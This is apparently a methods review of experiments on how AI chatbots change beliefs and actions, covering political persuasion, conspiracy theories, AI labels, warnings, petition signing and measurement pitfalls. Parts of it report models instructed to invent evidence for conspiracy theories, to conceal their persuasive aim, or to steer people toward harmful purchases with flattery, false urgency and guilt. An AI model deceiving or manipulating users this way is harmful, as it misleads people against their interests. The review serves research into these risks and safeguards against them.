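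The researchers also tried two post-training methods of their own on open models, in a factorial design. Training a model to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the other method, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one that a second model, called a reward model, predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, and it made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, the reward model added only 0.6 points.

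**Personalization** added 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6). The model received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. In later experiments, it also received details such as age and political party. None of the methods added more than 1 point.

Prompting the model to use **information** had a larger effect. Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned prompts. A prompt to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, had smaller effects than the basic prompt.

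Prompts that led the model to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that this information density is a key reason AI conversation persuades. They randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, so their evidence for the effect of information density is weaker than their evidence for the effect of prompts. A prompt to use facts may also persuade people by making the model sound more confident or write longer replies.

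The instruction to use facts also reduced the share of the March version of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% under the other prompts. The researchers told one model to make up information to test whether falsehoods themselves persuade. This did not make the model significantly more persuasive (the estimated change was −0.7 points), but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

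Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations of these ingredients. Conversations that used these combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions.

### Removing ingredients from conspiracy dialogues

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* investigates why. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model condensed this into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to the AI. The analysis included only people who began at 50 or above.

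The first experiment was an ablation study with 1,290 American adults and GPT-4. The second had 903 people and used GPT-5.2.

| Condition | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue: the AI argues with evidence | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
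| Participants told that this is a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before participants give their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Belief in this group fell by 7.2 points less than in the standard dialogue (95% interval 2.8 to 11.4), after adjusting for people's first ratings. The single message kept about 79% of the standard effect (interval 58% to 101%), so dialogue may still add to the effect.

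None of the other ingredients was necessary for a large effect, but the experiment can't show that they contribute nothing. Each comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it would probably have missed an ingredient responsible for a quarter of the effect.

Taking away the evidence also changed how the model argued. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions of the first experiment, and used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. The comparison is therefore between an AI that argues from evidence and one that tells stories. Costello and colleagues also note that source citations and precise claims disappeared along with the facts, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

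The short replies give evidence on whether more claims persuade more. They had half as many words as the standard replies and 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. If each claim added 0.3 points, as the political experiments suggest, the effect should have been about 2.6 points smaller. Instead it was 2.7 points larger, and the interval, from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 larger, excludes a 2.6-point drop. This doesn't directly contradict the political experiments, because the two projects counted claims differently and studied different beliefs. The result fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount.

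### What the AI says and who people think is talking

People might respond to the AI's arguments, or to the fact that an AI is making them. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the author the same and randomizing whether participants believe it is an AI.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Tomaino and S. Jung published the experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

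The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's position is fixed, so they don't bother to argue. People who argue come up with more reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. In tests of this explanation, the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't reply to.

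Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design but found that the label did not significantly change how far belief fell. They told each of 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an expert. They separately randomized whether the model wrote in a human-like style, which made no significant difference either. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

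The two results may be compatible because the comparison groups differ. Tomaino's participants compared an AI with an ordinary stranger. An expert has more authority than a stranger, which could offset any advantage the AI has. The topics also differ, and people may give more weight to evidence when discussing a factual claim than when discussing exercise times.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs even though people see them as AI. But Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told the messages came from AI, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* That finding is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's one-way messages, where the advantage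 disappeared. The evidence does not yet justify assuming that an AI label generally helps or hurts.

To measure the effect of labeling a speaker as an AI, a study should randomize the label rather than ask participants whom they thought they were talking to. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that in the trial of debates with GPT-4, participants who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. But they may have decided that the opponent was an AI because its arguments were unusually good.

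A label also has to change whether people believe they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot, with or without a prominent notice that it was AI. Opinions moved by 13.1 points with the notice and 12.6 without it. In both groups, 98–99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. The trial shows that such a notice does little when people already know they are talking to an AI, but it can't show how the notice would affect people who don't know.

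### When the treatment is a safeguard

In some trials, every participant talks to a persuasive AI, and the researchers randomize who gets a protection against it. The control condition is the persuasive chat without the protection.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning told people that language models can be confident but wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced opinion change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

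The AI argued against the participant's first answer unless that answer was near the middle, so regression to the mean could make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Orchinik and Rand point out that this doesn't bias the comparison between warned and unwarned people, since both groups have the same problem.

This reasoning applies to the difference in points but not fully to the 48.1%, because the denominator of that percentage is the unwarned group's whole change, including any regression to the mean. Suppose unwarned people move by 8 points, 2 of which are regression to the mean, and warned people move by 4. The warning has then removed 4 of the 6 points that the AI caused, or two-thirds of the persuasion, although dividing 4 by 8 gives half. Researchers could estimate the size of this error by adding a third group that has an unrelated chat.

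Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar reduction with a more explicit notice. A third group in their trial saw the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The notice revealed all of this together, so the trial can't show which part people reacted to.

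These results seem to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. One reason may be that the notice disclosed the AI's goal but did not warn of bias or concealment. People may also discount one-sided arguments about policy more readily than evidence about a factual claim. The conspiracy experiment was also too small to settle the matter, because its interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6.1 points, over half the effect, to a gain of 2.5.

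A safeguard can have unwanted effects, so a trial should look for them. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI (−0.8 points on a 100-point scale, interval −2.4 to 0.7). But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, making the model seem politically biased also lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their views again.

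A warning could also make people ignore an AI that is right. To test this, researchers could vary both the warning and the AI, so that within the warned and unwarned groups, some people talk to a misleading model and others talk to one that describes the evidence fairly. A good warning would reduce the misleading model's influence much more than the accurate model's.

### Why participants usually know their group

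In a drug trial, a placebo can keep patients from knowing whether they got the drug. This blinding is rarely possible when the treatment is a conversation with an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, almost all participants who saw no label still recognized the chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

Participants' expectations can become part of the measured effect. Someone who expects a chatbot to know everything may accept its advice without checking. Someone in an uplift study who gets only web search may feel unfairly treated and give up early, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. A warning also creates expectations because it hints at what the researchers are studying. Some people may then report less change because they don't want to seem gullible.

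Paskov and colleagues explain that researchers can treat participants' expectations about AI either as a distortion or as a normal part of how people use it. The choice depends on the research question. A company that wants to know how its product will affect customers should usually let expectations influence the results, because customers will have them too. A trial that compares the abilities of two models should keep expectations the same by hiding which model each participant has.

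Researchers can still blind other parts of the trial. They can hide who had AI from the people who grade participants' work. They can also have the control group chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, so that both groups talk to an AI and participants don't learn what is being compared. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the group assignment from the chatbot's server, so the chatbot couldn't treat the groups differently.

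Researchers can also randomize participants' expectations. In a trial of two models, they could tell half of each group that their model is the newest available and the other half that it is an old one. The trial would then measure the effect of expectations separately from the effect of the model itself. Researchers would have to tell some participants something false, as in Tomaino's study, where participants thought a chatbot was another person.

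## Measuring changes in belief

Researchers can measure people's beliefs only by asking about them, so a trial's result depends on the questions and on how the researchers calculate change from the answers.

### Choosing the question

A single question is quick, but every answer contains some random error. The same person might rate free buses at 55 today and 62 tomorrow. Averaging several questions about the same belief cancels part of this error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If any two of k similar questions correlate at r, the reliability of their average is:

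kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5 and three together have 0.75. Random error also widens the spread of answers, which makes effects look smaller in SDs. An effect of 0.30 SD on a perfect measure would appear as about 0.21 SD with the single question and 0.26 SD with all three.

Velez and colleagues averaged answers to three questions: whether the government should provide a universal basic income, whether it should pay $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Extra questions help only if they measure the same belief, and the third is broader than the others, since someone can want a guaranteed minimum without wanting the government to pay everyone.

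A single question makes more sense when every participant discusses something different, because no ready-made scale could cover all their topics. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. As in *Just the Facts*, an AI condensed the theory into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 to 100.

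A yes-or-no question is closer to a vote than a rating is, but it misses people whose opinions shift without changing their answer. When Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that occasionally inserted arguments about basic income, opinions on the three-question scale moved by 0.034 SD (one-sided p = 0.025). When they reduced the $1,500 question to yes or no, the estimate was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Researchers who care about a decision can ask for a rating and ask about the decision separately.

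Researchers also need a rating beforehand to know who began as an opponent. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Placing the first rating among unrelated questions, or in an earlier survey, makes this less likely.

Researchers have to choose which direction of change counts as positive. If the AI argues for free buses with half the participants and against them with the rest, the average change can be zero even though everyone was persuaded. Researchers usually reverse the sign for one half, so that positive numbers mean movement toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues had to reverse a few participants' ratings because the AI had phrased the statements they rated in favor of the official account.

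### One data set, three results

In this invented example, three chatbots argue for free buses. Each talks to eight people, and the three groups have the same first ratings.

| First rating | After chatbot A | After chatbot B | After chatbot C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 45 | 60 | 25 |
| 45 | 45 | 60 | 35 |
| 60 | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| 70 | 75 | 70 | 85 |
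| 80 | 85 | 80 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| **Mean change** | **+10** | **+5** | **0** |
| **Opponents who flipped** | **0%** | **50%** | **0%** |
| **Supporters who strengthened** | **0%** | **0%** | **100%** |

"Flipped" means crossing 50, and "strengthened" means covering at least half the remaining distance to 100, as in Google DeepMind's manipulation trial. Chatbot A has the largest mean change, mostly because it made two firm opponents less opposed, but it would win no votes. Chatbot B would win two votes with half of Chatbot A's mean change. Chatbot C polarizes people, and its mean change is zero because everyone moved but the shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

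Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the data could declare any of the three the most persuasive. They should therefore fix the main measure before collecting data and report the full spread of changes.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after the conversation, which took place in late August or early September 2024. The AI moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points, and people who initially opposed its candidate moved most. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, the shifts reached double digits.

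The researchers then repeated the trial around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found larger effects. They also asked people in all three countries how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to the named candidate's AI with people who talked to the opponent's, using the standard persuasion prompt.

| Candidate | Gain in stated vote, percentage points (95% interval) |
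| --- | --- |
| Harris, US | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| Trump, US | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Carney, Canada | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Each figure is the gap between two groups whose AIs argued for opposite sides, so it is larger than the effect of one AI compared with none. In Canada, for example, the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points among people who talked to the pro-Carney AI, while the gap between the groups was 8.4 points.

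*Nature* published the referees' objections and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 does not change anyone's vote and asked how many people had switched sides. The authors pointed to the vote-choice results. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that a scale running from Harris to Trump hides what people think of each candidate. A rating of 50 could mean equal support, equal dislike or no interest, and making people compare the candidates might exaggerate the effect. The authors replied that the comparison gave the cleanest measure, and that the vote question, which allowed a third candidate or not voting, showed shifts of a similar size. The similar shifts address the concern about exaggeration, but they don't show whether the AI made people like one candidate more or the other less.

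Another referee wanted a correction for the large number of statistical tests. The authors first argued that it was unnecessary because they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes per experiment, but they later added it. One secondary comparison in the psychedelics experiment was then no longer statistically significant, and they deleted the sentence that interpreted it. They could only add a caution to the paper in response to the objection that people who join online panels and agree to chat with an AI may be unusually easy to persuade.

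Nai and Vargiu also asked whether it was surprising that the AI argued politely and with facts, since its prompt told it to. The experiment in Poland addressed this by including an AI with no instructions on how to persuade. This AI used much the same strategies as the instructed one and was about as persuasive. Telling the AI to avoid facts made a bigger difference. In Canada, this instruction cut the 9.8-point gain for Poilievre by 6.9 points, though it did not significantly reduce the gain for Carney.

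### When participants guess what the researchers want

A demand effect occurs when participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Giving the control group an unrelated chat doesn't remove this effect, because only participants who heard the argument can guess which way their answers are supposed to change.

Describing a study neutrally to participants helps researchers measure changes in belief. According to the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. Nature Asia (2025) reported instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The quoted instructions don't mention persuasion, although many participants must have noticed it once the AI began praising one candidate.

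Researchers can also collect the final rating in a separate survey with no visible link to the chat. Or they can measure how much participants' answers depend on guessing the desired result, by telling a random part of each group which result the researchers hope for. If this hint barely changes the answers, such guessing is unlikely to explain a large effect.

### Ceilings and regression to the mean

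Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. Many participants in the American trial began at 0 or 100, so the average change understates how much the AI could have shifted people who had room to move. Lin and colleagues therefore reported initial opponents separately. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75. This left room for ratings to move in both directions, but the results don't apply to committed believers or firm skeptics.

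Selecting or splitting people by their first answer introduces regression to the mean, and the Canadian trial contains a clear example. Among Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney AI, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points in those who started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points in those who started at 100%. Much the same pattern could appear after a chat about an unrelated topic, because people at 100% could only stay or fall, and some of the others had probably given an unusually low first answer. The changes therefore don't show that the AI energized hesitant voters or put off the keenest ones.

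The solution is to apply the same rule for inclusion to every group and compare their final ratings, adjusting for their initial ratings. Compared with the pro-Poilievre AI, the pro-Carney AI raised Carney supporters' likelihood of voting by only 0.5 points (interval −1.8 to 2.7).

### Does the change last?

A change in belief matters more if it lasts until election day, so a trial should measure beliefs again after some weeks. Lin and colleagues did this in the United States after an average of 41 days, and 84% of participants returned. They reported that about a third of the change remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites this figure as evidence that such changes are not fleeting.

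The evidence for that figure is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues tested whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their first rating at the follow-up. Each point of immediate change was associated with 0.34 points of change from the first rating at the follow-up (interval 0.23 to 0.44). The estimate fell to 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their first rating.

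Regression to the mean can produce this result without any persuasion. If someone's first rating happens to be too low, both later ratings will probably be higher, which looks like a change that lasted. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the adjustment can't distinguish a low opinion from an accidentally low answer. If the errors in the three ratings are independent and equally large, the expected figure with no persuasion at all is:

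1 / (2 + v)

Here v is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of people's true opinions. If v is 0.25, the result is 0.44. The simulations could not reveal this because the researchers assumed that the first two ratings contained no random error. The size of the bias in the real data is unknown.

Comparing the original random groups at the follow-up avoids the problem. The gap in candidate preference was then 26% of its original size and not statistically significant. The groups still differed by 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5) in the share who said they would vote for Harris, but barely differed in the share for Trump. The trial therefore gives some evidence of a lasting effect but doesn't establish its size.

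In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that presented social media either favorably or evenly. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, still statistically significant. Because effects shrink and some people don't return, a follow-up needs more participants than the first measurement to be equally informative.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

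In *Just the Facts*, the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues randomized whether the AI argued that the participant's theory was true or false. The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| AI | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
| --- | --- | --- |
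| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. In the first experiment, however, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

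None of the experiments had a neutral control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. This matters little for the conclusion that AI can push belief both ways, but it matters more for comparing the two directions. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the true effects in the first row would be 14.6 and 11.1, and promotion would look stronger.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theories and often argued against them. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among people assigned to that condition.

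Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims left the effect of debunking almost unchanged but cut the effect of promotion by about 60%, partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. When it did argue, its effect was 64% as large as before, often because it selected true facts and left out the context. The before-and-after comparison isn't randomized. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, and the participants' average ages differed by 11 years. But the gap between 4.6 and 11.0 comes from comparing randomized groups within one experiment.

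After the final rating, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This shows that an immediate correction works at least briefly, but not how long the false belief would have lasted uncorrected or whether the correction lasts. Demand effects are also a serious concern, because participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims.

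In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, willingness to post in favor rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed the posts about three times as much as promotion did.

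Costello and colleagues argue that this asymmetry also counts against demand effects, which should have influenced the ratings and the posts equally. That assumption is doubtful because moving a slider to please a researcher is easier than writing a post in support of a conspiracy theory, which is embarrassing even when nobody will publish it.

### Movement and accuracy

All these measures record how far people's beliefs moved, so persuading someone of a falsehood scores as well as persuading them of the truth. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote conspiracy theories, people's belief in them fell by 14 points. This counts as a failure if the model is scored on following its instructions, but it probably made people's beliefs more accurate.

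To score accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer. Costello and colleagues checked each participant's theory with an AI fact-checker, which rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so in their experiments less belief nearly always meant more accurate belief. The same is true of much of the research on debunking. Velez and colleagues cite a pooled estimate, apparently from the AI Trials Observatory, that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy belief by 0.45 SD across nine trials. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, debunking reduced belief by 12.1 points, or 1.06 SD. The effect in SDs is this large largely because the experiment admitted only ratings between 25 and 75, which reduced the SD to about 11 points. With an SD of 25, the same fall would be 0.48 SD.

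A preference between Harris and Trump has no right answer, so a voter trial can't measure the accuracy of participants' beliefs unless it also asks factual questions. Lin and colleagues checked the AIs' claims and found that the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries. But this doesn't show what participants came to believe, because people can ignore false claims or draw false conclusions from true ones.

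An accuracy measure should include both true and false statements. Suppose people rate the true ones at 60 on average and the false ones at 40, and a chatbot raises both by 10 points. Accuracy would appear to improve if the measure used only the true statements, but the gap between true and false is still 20 points, so people are no better at telling them apart. Similarly, a chatbot that debunks everything would lower belief in true statements as well as false ones, but it would score well in a trial made up almost entirely of false theories.

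## Measuring actions, including harmful ones

People can agree with a chatbot without acting on it. Researchers who want to know whether an AI changes what people do, such as how they spend money or whether they cheat, therefore need a behavioral outcome. These outcomes range from what people say they intend to do to what researchers observe them doing.

### A ladder of outcomes

In this table, a chatbot has argued for free buses, and the researchers want to know whether people will act on it.

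| Outcome | Example | Weakness | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated intention | "How likely are you to sign a petition for free buses?" | Saying yes costs nothing, and people often don't do what they intend | Very low |
| Choice in a scenario | Participants imagine having £10 and say how much they would give the campaign | The choice has no consequences, and participants may be playing a role | Low, though false beliefs may remain |
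| Choice with real money | Participants give the campaign part of their study payment | The sums are small, and the researchers supplied the money minutes earlier | A small loss |
| Real act outside the study | Participants sign a real petition in their own name | A paid study prompted the act | Participants may regret the act, and it affects other people |

Real acts are the most convincing evidence, but researchers can use them only when the possible harm is small, as with signing a petition. They can't let a chatbot talk people into real debt, so trials of serious harm measure intentions, hypothetical choices or a minor wrong instead.

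Some outcomes fall between two rows of the table. In the Gemini 3 Pro trial, donors gave real bonus money to campaign groups that Google DeepMind had invented. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots, which had different personalities and asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Participants then split a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already liked. They couldn't keep any of it, so giving to the chatbot's charity cost them nothing. The personalities made no significant difference to donations overall, but only about 45 people talked to each chatbot. All eight chatbots asked for money, so the study can't show whether talking to a chatbot raised donations.

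### Signing real petitions

The clearest evidence on real actions comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two trials with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pig farming and asylum seekers' right to work. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI that the researchers had instructed to persuade them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The control group, about a fifth of participants, talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

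Everyone could then sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign organization, and pressed the final button. The researchers passed these details to the petition website without storing them.

In the 2025 trial, which had 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers also measured donations and effort:

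- Participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4. The persuasion group gave 8p more on average.
- They could click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click for the organization. The persuasion group clicked 2.3 more times, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.
- They could move the money they had raised to another charity. The persuasion group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organization.

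The 2026 trial had 9,950 participants and compared eight persuasion strategies. Signing rose by 19.7 points on average.

| Strategy | What the AI tries to do | Rise in signing, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to small promises to a pledge | 20.6 |
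| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labeling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show that individual actions get results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

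Some of the petitions and models differed between the 2025 and 2026 trials, and participants weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The larger effect in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the new strategies were better than the 2025 prompts.

In the 2026 trial, the strategies differed significantly (p = 0.002), but even the weakest had about two-thirds the effect of the strongest. Most of the effect may therefore come from something they shared. All eight AIs discussed the cause with the participant and tried to get a signature, while the control group never talked about the petition. A leaflet might have achieved part of the 19.7-point effect. In the Gemini 3 Pro trial, where the comparison group read one-sided cards, the AI's advantage on petition signing was only about 6 points.

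Participants were also paid to stay in the conversation. Outside a study, a campaign would first have to persuade people to talk to its chatbot for seven minutes, which may be harder than getting them to sign.

### Why changing opinions and changing actions came apart

The researchers also measured support for the petition before and after the conversation. The AI conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the 2025 trial and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the 2026 trial. The researchers conclude that studies of opinions may predict behavior poorly.

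The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because they are based on only 15 and eight data points. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Each condition in the 2025 trial also had only about 430 people, so chance alone would typically move its estimated effect on signing by about 2 percentage points, making any real relationship harder to see.

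The comparison between prompts is more convincing. In 2025, telling the AI to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But both kinds of prompt raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In 2026, facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for gaining signatures. This limits how useful the earlier finding about facts in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* is to a campaign that wants people to act.

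One possible explanation is that persuasion and mobilization affect different people. Suppose Ana already rates free buses 7 out of 7 but has never signed anything. A chatbot can't raise her rating, but it can get her to sign. Ben moves from 2 to 4 but still has no wish to sign. A trial that measures only opinions would detect the effect on Ben but not the one on Ana. The data fit this account: opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. The researchers checked that the lack of room at the top of the rating scale didn't explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so a new trial is needed to confirm it.

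People may also sign because of social pressure, since refusing can feel awkward after a long, friendly conversation, even if the arguments had no effect. Genç and colleagues found something similar with donations. People rated the pessimistic chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more to their charity. Researchers could test this explanation by letting some participants sign a day later, in private, with no chatbot present.

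Whatever the explanation, a researcher who wants to know which model or prompt gets people to act should measure the action itself.

### Harmful choices in imaginary situations

Bad purchases, unlike petitions, are too harmful to use in a trial, so Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used imaginary decisions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three situations each, for a total of 699 choices. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication. Others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

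Each situation came with a prewritten request from an imaginary user and four options, one good for that user and three harmful. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. The harmful emotional responses were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all the options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

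All three agents ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral agent tried to help the participant. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and a list of tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| Share of choices | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
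| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: preferred a harmful option at the end | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: preferred a harmful option at the end | 34% | 63% | 60% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but only the figures in the table are consistent with the paper's detailed results.)

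Sabour and colleagues emphasize shifts in preference, but these include people who moved from one harmful option to another. Final preferences, calculated here from the published percentages, are a better measure of what share of people ended up preferring a harmful option. That share was 33 percentage points higher with the manipulative agent than with the neutral one in the financial situations, and 29 points higher in the emotional ones.

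These gaps overstate the harm from manipulation because the neutral agent gave good advice, which moved people to the best option in about 30% of cases. The gaps therefore include both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. A third group that rated the options twice without advice would have separated the two effects.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference, so Sabour and colleagues concluded that a hidden goal is enough. But the trial was too small to show that the tactics are useless. In the financial situations, the 95% interval for the difference in harmful shifts runs from about 15 points fewer to 11 points more, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making three choices.

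### Does a hypothetical choice show harmful action?

A hypothetical choice shows that the AI changed how people judged the options, which matters because bad judgments can lead to bad purchases. But participants were choosing for an imaginary person whose budget and needs they had just read about, so they had little reason to resist bad advice. Someone spending their own money might look for reviews, wait a day or notice that they couldn't afford the product. In the finance part of the Gemini 3 Pro trial, for example, the AI's advantage over the cards was much smaller when people staked real money than when they divided an imaginary sum.

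The percentages in the table could also be too low. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical illnesses to protect them, and some of those people may be easier to manipulate. A real chatbot could also keep trying to manipulate someone for months. The percentages are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people would act on such advice in ordinary life.

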